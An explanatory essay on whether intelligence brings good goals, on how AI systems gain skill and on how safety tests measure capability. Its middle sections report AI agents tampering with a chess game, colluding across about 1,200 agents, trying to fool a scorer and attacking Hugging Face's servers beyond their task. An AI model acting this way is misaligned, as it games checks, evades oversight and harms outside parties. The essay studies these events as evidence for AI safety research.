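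There are exceptions, because an AI can sometimes serve its goal by changing it. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach if it refuses, but will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because that leaves more paperclips.

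Such cases do limit the orthogonality thesis. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two versions of it. Under the strong version, more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. Under the weak version, more or less any such pair is possible in some environment. The captor is a counterexample only to the strong version. The argument about risk requires a claim between the two, that dangerous goals could last in the environments where people are likely to build advanced AI.

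On the improved AlphaGo, Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon confuse an agent that can't consider whether a claim is true with one that considers the claim but doesn't accept it. A superintelligent AI could certainly consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it wouldn't accept it, and greater intelligence would only make it less likely to. The same may apply to "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal." If the AI's only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins for it. The claim is then false, because "everything else being equal" holds the number of wins fixed.

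This reply makes the result depend on what "utility" means to the AI, but Häggström's argument doesn't require the AI to misunderstand moral language. He expects the AI to agree that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, and to carry on anyway, because increasing that balance isn't its goal.

### The argument on the forum

Müller and Cannon also shared their paper on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Several readers made a point close to Häggström's, that the orthogonality thesis concerns an agent's goals, not which claims it can consider. An account called VCM, evidently Müller's, replied that under the paper's interpretation, the thesis means that an agent can't even consider whether a world with much pleasure is better than a world with much pain. The paper's objection would be strong if the thesis meant this, but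 Bostrom's wording doesn't limit what an agent can consider.

Another reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it could be out of control, not that it definitely would be. VCM accepted this and said the argument might need a different structure. He also offered a more formal version, which says that existential risk exists if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals. This version makes the dispute clearer because it depends less on whether two premises use "intelligence" in the same way and more on whether one system could have both properties.

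Some readers gave AIXI as an example of a system that would be superintelligent by most standards and yet never change its goal. Müller and Cannon agree that AIXI can't revise its rewards, but they take this as a sign that it can't reason about its goals at all. Both sides are right about AIXI, so it is a poor test of what an agent would do if it could reason about its goals.

VCM conceded that the authors "have no theory of goals", or of whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge the others. This is a serious gap, because Häggström's argument depends on such a goal. VCM added that if an AI reflects on its goals, the results shouldn't be random. A reader replied that they could be non-random and still terrible, for instance if AIs consistently concluded that humans were evil because humans had enslaved them. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* makes the related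 point that the ability to develop new goals may lead an AI away from human norms.

### If there are moral facts

Häggström concedes that his argument could fail if three things are all true: there are objective moral facts (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it held, the paperclip maker would work out that its goal was worthless and drop it.

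He also admits to some circular reasoning. When a colleague asked why a brilliant AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, he answered that an AI that changed its mind never really had paperclips as its final goal. But this answer assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is what the two sides disagree about.

He doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. For instance, if the Tall Order has a 30% probability and would remove the danger completely, a 10% risk would fall to 7%. But it might not remove the danger. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality consists in maximising pleasure, in which case a perfectly moral AI might replace us with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

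A reflecting AI might also be able to settle on any of several goals, more than the single goal the Tall Order allows but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis suggests. Its designers would then have to find out which of these goals are good for us and choose a starting point that leads the AI to one of them.

Realists have tried to make the Tall Order more plausible. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know facts that aren't part of nature, such as mathematical facts, and that it could learn moral facts in the same way. *Against Coercion* (2026) says humans and AI have a "decent chance" of agreeing on values if moral truths are like mathematical ones. It adds that a genuinely moral AI would follow the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But an AI could accept all of this and still make paperclips,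 unless moral knowledge also motivates.

The philosopher Leonard Dung addresses this last condition in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He starts by granting Müller and Cannon nearly everything they claim about reflection. He accepts that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any human and write excellent ethics papers. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that such a system might not care about morality.

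Moral internalism is the view that moral judgement and motivation go together. Its strongest form says that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be motivated to do it, which seems to rule out an AI that understands morality and ignores it. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of how anyone will behave. For example, a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor makes a genuine moral judgement in calling an act wrong. Similarly, if an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, internalists could deny that it had sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is not comforting.

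In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower. An argument for AI safety therefore can't simply assume that both views are true, though the survey doesn't settle whether they are.

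### Why people change their minds

People still seem to be a counterexample, because we do revise our goals. Häggström thinks this may be because we are confused about what we want and try different aims until one suits us, rather than because we are more intelligent. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That is too simple, since hunger strikers can decide that something matters more to them than eating. Dung also replies, more modestly, that humans and AI systems may just differ in this respect.

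He thinks current training methods give some reason to expect this. In reinforcement learning, developers can choose almost any reward for a system to pursue. Some game-playing systems have learned to go in circles forever because this earned points, though it was unrelated to the purpose of the game. Greater skill made them better at collecting points but did not make the points more worthwhile.

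Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a very wide range of real-world skills whatever its reward. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in this way, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to think that a learner needs some values to pick out what is worth learning. It doesn't show that those values must be good for anyone else, since a fox learns a great deal about hens in order to eat them.

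*General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis written mainly for philosophers, argues that people who expect intelligence to bring morality should give positive reasons for expecting it. That is fair, but people who use the thesis to predict a catastrophe also need to show that a superintelligence is likely to have terrible goals, not just that it could.

### Changing the frame without changing the goal

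Müller and Cannon's own examples suggest that an agent can widen its frame without gaining a new final goal, either by finding a new means to a goal it already has or by recalling another that matters more to it. The general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. Omohundro's computer looks for electricity as a means to playing chess well. An adult who lets a child win presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began.

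This gives a less arbitrary way to sort the improved AlphaGo's thoughts, because whether something is relevant to the AI depends on what it is trying to do. If it wants to win at Go, being turned off matters because it would then lose. It can also know that others are suffering, but this gives it a reason to act only if the suffering affects the game, for instance because people would try to stop it. This is a reply to Müller and Cannon, who ask why the AI's realisations would stop before it saw the relevance of ethics.

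Their question is harder to dismiss for agents without a single fixed goal. People have many conflicting aims, and thinking about them can change which ones they act on. Language models may be more like people in this respect than like the paperclip maker, since they are trained on human writing and then further trained in several ways. Häggström describes what an agent with one stable goal would do, but doesn't show that advanced AI will be such an agent.

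Palisade Research's 2025 chess experiment provides evidence about whether AI systems leave the frame of a task. OpenAI's o1-preview and a model from DeepSeek tried to tamper with the game without any hint from the researchers. Two older kinds of model, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so only after being told that normal play would not work. The models had learned about computers in training and could run commands, so they had the ideas and the means to go beyond chess moves. They were still following their instruction, which was to win.

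### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

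Many of the tasks were impossible to do as intended. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and they soon discovered a shortcut to the hidden text for every task. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly because they hoped to find clues there.

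In a few days, the agents had moved from a weakness in one program to how the test was marked, and then to another company's servers. This makes it hard to maintain that a system working on a set task can't look beyond it. Müller and Cannon could say that language models are already in the middle of their continuum. But on their account, a system that can widen its frame this far should also be able to reflect on whether it ought to, and the report suggests that the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task but joined in anyway.

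This looks like a case of understanding a moral reason without being sufficiently moved by it. However, the investigators relied on AI models to read most of the material, which ran to over a thousand transcripts, many of them extremely long. They warn that these models made mistakes and may have portrayed the agents too charitably. The agents were also far from superintelligent, so someone who accepts the Tall Order could still expect a more intelligent agent to behave better.

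The incident is weaker evidence about what the agents ultimately wanted. Wanting to pass the test would explain much of what they did, and one reader of Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) suggested that they were just trying very hard to complete the task. But some agents risked their own chances of passing by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. Cotra reports that they often helped one another even when it did nothing for their own task, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, so they may have been following several learned habits rather than a single final goal.

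It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was new to the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced it, and OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. The agents may therefore have practised leaving the frame, even if nobody meant to teach them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". From this we know how the agents' behaviour differed from what OpenAI wanted, but not whether they would have kept the same aims after longer reflection.

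Müller and Cannon have still found a gap in the standard argument. The argument also needs the claim that understanding morality better doesn't by itself make an agent act morally. Häggström and Dung give good reasons to believe this, and the July incident fits it. But the claim is about how minds work, so no definition of intelligence can establish it.

### Using Chollet's definition instead

Defining intelligence as Chollet's conversion ratio would make the orthogonality thesis easier to accept, because his formula has no term for what the learner wants. Two learners could acquire skills equally efficiently and then use them for opposite goals.

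Including moral questions among the tasks wouldn't change this. An efficient learner would need only a few examples to predict which acts people call wrong, but making such predictions is a skill, and Dung's professor has it too. If the tasks were scored on conduct instead of answers, the learner might behave well only when it expected to be scored.

The singularity claim is harder to restate using Chollet's definition. A learner could convert experience into skill more efficiently than any other system measured, but if it had only practised noughts and crosses, people would have no trouble controlling it. Its efficiency would help it learn other things quickly, perhaps including how to design better AI, but only if it had access to the relevant information and some way to act on what it learned. Using Chollet's definition in both premises would give "intelligence" a single meaning, but the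 argument would then need another premise about which skills the system already has, or how soon it could acquire enough of them to escape human control.

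## Whether an inefficient learner can be dangerous

How soon an AI could acquire dangerous skills depends on how efficiently it learns, but also on how much practice it can get and what else holds it back. Chollet wrote about the other limits in 2017, two years before he published his definition, in an essay called "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". An intelligence explosion is the process that Good described, in which machines design ever better machines. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

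### The 2017 exchange

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control eight arms, and children who grow up without other people don't develop normal human abilities. He concluded that designers couldn't keep making an AI more intelligent just by improving its "brain", just as a factory couldn't keep raising its output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

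Yudkowsky agreed that every learner needs some experience, but replied that this doesn't mean it needs a lot, or that the experience takes long to get. If an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. He also rejected Chollet's use of the No Free Lunch theorem to deny that intelligence can be general. His example compares several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

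- One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for one coin and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2), so after four heads in a row the chance is 5/6. Within a couple of hundred tosses it gets close to 73% for the first coin, and it can learn any other bias as well.
- A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only conclude that heads comes up a third of the time.

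None of these does better than chance when averaged over every possible sequence. But the real world has patterns, and a person can learn more kinds of sequence there than Laplace's rule can.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about what people's limits show. Chollet argued that if brains were the main limit on achievement, people with the highest IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't. In *François Chollet*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that even Einstein had to meet the right problem at the right time and might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains share one design, so differences between people tell us little about what another design could do. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean humans can't. Similarly, no person could have worked out Go alone and then beaten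 the champions, but AlphaGo Zero did it after three days of playing itself.

The Go example shows that human achievement is not a general upper limit for machines. It is weaker evidence that an AI could surpass people in science or politics, where it can't start again after every mistake.

They also disagreed about whether self-improvement speeds up. Chollet regards science as the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. But he says scientific progress stays roughly steady even as science consumes exponentially more resources, because each improvement exposes a new bottleneck.

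Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He broadly accepted that recent science has not accelerated, but blamed human institutions and the difficulty of passing knowledge from one brain to another. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, their progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous change.

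Neither analogy is conclusive. The economy grew along with its population and its stock of machines, so its growth doesn't show that a fixed group of researchers would keep accelerating. Science has depended on people, who take decades to train and can't be copied, so its record may be a poor guide to AI. Chollet also conceded to the interviewer that explosive growth in ability at one particular kind of task was "probably possible to some extent". That matters for risk because an AI doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous.

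### Skill without intelligence

Chollet's definition implies that an unintelligent system could do serious harm. In a 2018 essay, "What Worries Me About AI", he wrote that the algorithms that choose what people see online could learn to steer users' opinions and behaviour. He thought this would not take superintelligence and that existing technology might be enough. In 2024, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that memorisation can automate almost anything as long as conditions don't change. In his view, intelligence is necessary only for dealing with change, novelty and uncertainty.

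François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* compares a trained neural network to a static database, which can't adapt to change. But developers can train a new version. If that takes six weeks and the relevant conditions change once a year, a system that can't adapt will be out of date for only about six weeks a year. New conditions protect people from such a system only if they arrive faster than developers can retrain it.

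Chollet also doubted that a language model could invent a better AI. In 2024 he told Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's site, that such models couldn't even solve ARC puzzles that a four-year-old can do. That reason no longer holds after the 2026 ARC results. He also argued that a typical senior software engineer is excellent at solving new problems but could not invent artificial general intelligence. One engineer working alone could not, but thousands of people work on AI research, and developers could run thousands of copies of a model.

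Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a more recent post in which Chollet says that intelligence has an upper bound because it is a conversion ratio. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to the bound. Machines would have advantages in speed, memory and recall, but in his view people can get most of these from tools.

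Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but can't help anyone think about all of them at once. He believes this is why AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded where people had failed for decades. He also fears that people won't be able to steer a general AI whose reasoning they can't follow. His theory of how human thought works is speculative. A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on that theory, is that a limit on the conversion ratio doesn't limit skill. If two learners were both at the bound, the one with a million times more practice would still be far more skilled.

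### Many specialists or one generalist

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways for AI to become good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers train a system for each task, as DeepMind trained separate networks for chess and Go. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned on some tasks to do new ones with little or no extra training, as GPT-3 did. Ngo saw these as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundaries between tasks are arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero trained against itself and then played opponents with other styles, which could count as one task or two.

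He expected task-based training to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, perhaps even in much of medicine, law and mathematics. He did not expect it to produce a good chief executive. The job depends on the company's industry, culture, rivals and government, which nobody can simulate well, and there are far too few chief executives to provide the billions of training steps that reinforcement learning often needs. An AI would have to learn planning and adaptation from tasks that offer plenty of practice, then apply those abilities to running a company.

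Eric Drexler was more optimistic about specialised systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he argued that AI could do almost everything people want without any single system being a general agent. He imagined a growing collection of services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of these jobs would be to develop new services. Drexler considered automating this research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself.

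Drexler's services would be dangerous mainly because people could combine them for a harmful purpose, or come to depend on a network of services that nobody understands. But someone has to decide to build each service, which gives developers a chance to notice a dangerous one. A system that generalises may have skills nobody planned or tested for, and may use them for its own aims.

One way an inefficient learner can be dangerous is by producing an efficient one. Inefficient learning can therefore lead to a generalist as well as to specialists. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but only because of very inefficient training on hundreds of billions of words. Evolution is a more extreme case, since it eventually produced a brain that can learn physics in a few years.

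Chollet told Preposterous Universe that repeating evolution inside a computer could work in theory but would take far too much computing power, since it would try ideas that a researcher would know to skip. This is a good objection to blind search, but it applies less to training neural networks, which adjusts them in a direction that reduces their errors.

### Ten thousand times the practice

An inefficient learner can make up for its inefficiency with more practice, and an AI can get that practice quickly by running many copies. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a skill, and an AI that works at the same speed needs 10,000 times as much practice, or 10 million hours. A single copy would take more than 1,100 years. If 10,000 copies practise in parallel and share everything they learn, each needs only 1,000 hours. Practising day and night, they finish in six weeks, while a person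 who practises eight hours a day takes about four months.

The AI has another advantage after training, because developers can copy it as often as they like, while every person has to spend 1,000 hours learning the skill. With more than 10,000 copies running, its 10 million hours of practice come to less than 1,000 hours per copy, and with a million copies they come to 10. Chollet's formula doesn't account for this because it measures one learner, regardless of how many copies exist.

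AlphaGo Zero, a real example, played 4.9 million games in its three days of training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,300 years to play that many. Yudkowsky cites the three days as evidence of how quickly a machine can outdo us. On Chollet's view, the number of games shows how inefficiently it learned. Both are right, but someone who has to prepare for a machine's arrival needs to know how quickly it can outdo us.

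Sharing is not quite as simple as the example assumes, because copies that start with the same knowledge make many of the same mistakes. At some point, what one more copy learns adds little to what the rest have learned. Harder tasks seem to leave more room for parallel practice. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI studied how many examples a network can usefully learn from at each step of training, and found a limit of tens of thousands for a standard set of photographs but millions for the video game Dota 2.

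### When more copies don't help

Copies of an AI system can practise in parallel only if they have something to practise on and a way to tell success from failure. A Go program has both, but nobody has a simulator that shows how a country would respond to a new policy. Ten thousand copies practising on a bad simulator would all learn the same wrong lessons.

Slow feedback also limits how quickly a learner can improve. Suppose a learner has to try something, see the result and use it to choose what to try next, 20 times in a row. If each result takes a month, those 20 rounds take 20 months however many copies of the learner are running. More copies can try more things each month, which may reduce the number of rounds needed, but each round still takes a month.

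Some events, such as the Cuban missile crisis, are too rare to practise on. An AI trying to escape human control might also get only one chance, because a failed attempt would alert people and could lead them to shut it down. In that case it would have to succeed with skills it had acquired elsewhere, so generalisation would matter more than the amount of practice.

Finally, opponents can adapt. KataGo kept losing to the ring attack because it was frozen while its attacker learned. An AI attacker that needs 10,000 attempts to find a weakness would fail if the defenders noticed and fixed it after 100.

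### Cyberattack, persuasion and biology

Cyberattack meets most of the conditions for mass practice. Developers can copy a program, let an AI attack it thousands of times and check automatically whether each attack worked, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The agents in that test also shared what they learned, so one could use another's discovery without retraining. Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, so the agents must have applied their skills to a target they had not been given to practise on. Defenders adapt, but many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix.

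Some kinds of persuasion are easier for an AI to practise than others. An AI can hold millions of conversations at once, and some results, such as donations, are immediate. In a 2025 study of political persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues used past conversations to train a model that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies. They found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Lasting influence is harder to practise because it can take a year or more to find out whether a change in belief has lasted. People may also become more suspicious of AI as they learn what it can do.

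Much of biology depends on slow physical experiments. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and practice by extra copies could not have replaced that work. Laboratory work also requires practical skill, not just knowledge. In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that mimic the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some had help from language models and the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, which is no clear difference, although the group with models did slightly better on most individual tasks. The trial took place in mid-2025, and newer models may help more. A skilled team with its own laboratory might also benefit more than novices, because it could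 already do the practical work.

### AI research by AI

Some parts of AI research suit mass practice, such as writing programs, which either run or fail, and running small experiments, which can finish in minutes. But training a leading model takes months and a large share of a company's computers, so nobody can do it thousands of times to see what works.

Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for the second. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

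Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If writing code took a quarter of researchers' time and AI reduced that time to zero, they would still need the other three-quarters, so their work would go only a third faster. Some of the remaining work is hard to automate. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

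An independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), found a similar division. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that agents' judgement about research is weaker than their skill at carrying it out.

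AI does better where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports Anthropic's claim that an unreleased version of Claude improved a mathematical bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. The bound is related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Two mathematicians examined the result, and a computer can verify its proof. According to the article, no AI has yet developed its own successor without people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that one will be able to by the end of 2028.

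### What self-improvement would improve

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes recursive self-improvement as a closed loop in which an AI improves itself and the improved version is even better at making improvements. The loop could raise skill, the conversion ratio or both.

The AI could write new practice problems and programs to mark the answers. Its successor would be more skilled because it had practised more, but it would not learn more efficiently. The AI could also make training cheaper. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. Chollet had told Preposterous Universe in 2024 that a combination of a language model and search might be capable of invention. In 2025, Google said that AlphaEvolve had sped up one part of the software for training Gemini by 23%, which reduced the total training time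 by 1%. Savings like this leave the conversion ratio unchanged but let developers buy more practice for the same money. Only a training method that needed fewer examples would raise the ratio, and it would usually raise skill as well.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose doubling an AI's ability takes 12 months, and the AI then does twice as much research per month. But the next doubling may need more research than the last.

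| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the top row, the times shrink so fast that even an endless series of doublings would take only 48 months, although some other limit would intervene. The bottom row is closer to what Chollet expects. The top row assumes that research output doubles whenever ability does. If a shortage of chips meant that twice the ability produced only 1.4 times the research, each doubling in that row would take slightly longer than the one before.

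A shortage of data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that it might hold back recursive self-improvement. An AI that can only raise its successor's skill by adding practice will run short of data first in fields where practice is slow or expensive. More efficient learning would matter most in those fields. If an AI needed 20 laboratory experiments to master a dangerous technique instead of 20,000, the slowness of laboratory work would offer much less protection.

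## What safety tests and rules should measure

A safety test can measure what an AI system can already do or how quickly it could learn to do more. Most existing tests measure current skills, but nobody can test every skill. If all of a system's skills depended on one general ability, testing a handful of them would predict the others, including the dangerous ones, but each dangerous skill would need its own test if the skills were independent.

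### How factor analysis works

Psychologists use factor analysis to study the same question in people. The method starts from the correlations between scores on many tests and looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain those scores. Two tests have a correlation of 1 if their scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if knowing one score doesn't help predict the other. If the language models that do well at maths also do well at coding and history, a single number for each model may predict all three scores. Researchers call the quantity behind this number a general factor.

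They usually report how much of the variance, or spread in the scores, one factor accounts for. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, its share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five unrelated tests, the share is 20%, the same as any single test would capture. It rises to 60% if the tests have a correlation of 0.5, and to 92% if the correlation is 0.9.

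One factor can account for a large share of the variation in test scores even if no single ability causes it. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5 without any general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made an argument of this kind in 1916. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore separates the statistical pattern from the claim that a single capacity causes it.

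### One factor or several

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

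Later work supports this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the correlation is nearly as high between different kinds of benchmarks as between benchmarks of the same kind.

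Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different result in an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to researchers applying the method before its preconditions are met. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

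Ilić and Gignac's tests show why coverage matters. The tests didn't cover spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and two of the three tests of reasoning about new problems were mathematical. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor they found reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what models have already learned. Factor analysis can't settle this, because a fast learner and a slow learner with more practice can get the same scores.

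### Why the scores rise together

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything. In Krakauer's sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. When he removed the part of each score that the release date predicted, it still captured 77%.

Another explanation for the general factor is size, because larger models, which have more adjustable numbers, tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor partly reflects size. The average correlation between scores on 19 sets of reasoning problems was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed what size predicted. Models of the same size still tended to do well or badly on many of the sets together.

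*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models, many of them variants of the same few originals. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor. The part of instruction-following skill not explained by the general factor depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned a model. Some of the tuning that improved this skill was associated with worse scores on puzzles that require reasoning about a long story. Of the models in the top 1% of the public leaderboard, only one stayed in the top 1% when Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor.

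The general factor may reflect a real ability even though size drives it, because a bigger network might have more of some general ability. But developers also train bigger networks on more text, and different companies use much of the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Scores on different tests could rise together simply because companies work on all the tested skills at once.

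Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a "deep" world and a "contingent" one, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, abilities are independent, and developers have to invest in each one separately.

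The article's own data offer weak evidence for the contingent world, as the article acknowledges. The first component captured about half the variance. The second, which was barely distinguishable from noise, separated models that were good at operating computers but weak at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the computer-use end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product.

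### Weaknesses that every model shares

A general factor describes differences between models, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share. Suppose ten models score from 20% to 90% on chemistry, and all score zero at remembering last week's conversation. The memory scores don't vary, so they can't weaken the general factor, however important memory is.

Average scores also hide unevenness within a subject. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, and notes that small changes in wording can turn success into failure. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness. On certain benchmarks, for instance, larger models do worse than smaller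 ones, and longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy.

A model that scores well above its predecessors on general benchmarks has probably improved at dangerous tasks too, so a large gain is a reason to test for dangerous capabilities. A modest average score doesn't rule out danger, because the model may have had special training in one harmful skill.

### A single scale for capability

Epoch AI nevertheless uses the correlations to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. For example, if model A beats model B on an easy benchmark, and model C beats A on a hard one, the index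 will generally place C above B.

Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. But a point has no meaning outside the index, and the spacing between scores depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. The index can therefore show that a new model is ahead of the last one, but no particular score marks where a model becomes dangerous.

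### METR's time horizon

METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, measures tasks by the time they take a human expert, a unit that is easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate this time for each task, then fit a curve that relates it to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

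The curve has two numbers for each model. The first, h, is the 50% horizon, and the second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, METR (2026) gives the formula

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is four hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, it is only 15 minutes. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ greatly in how often they succeed at short tasks.

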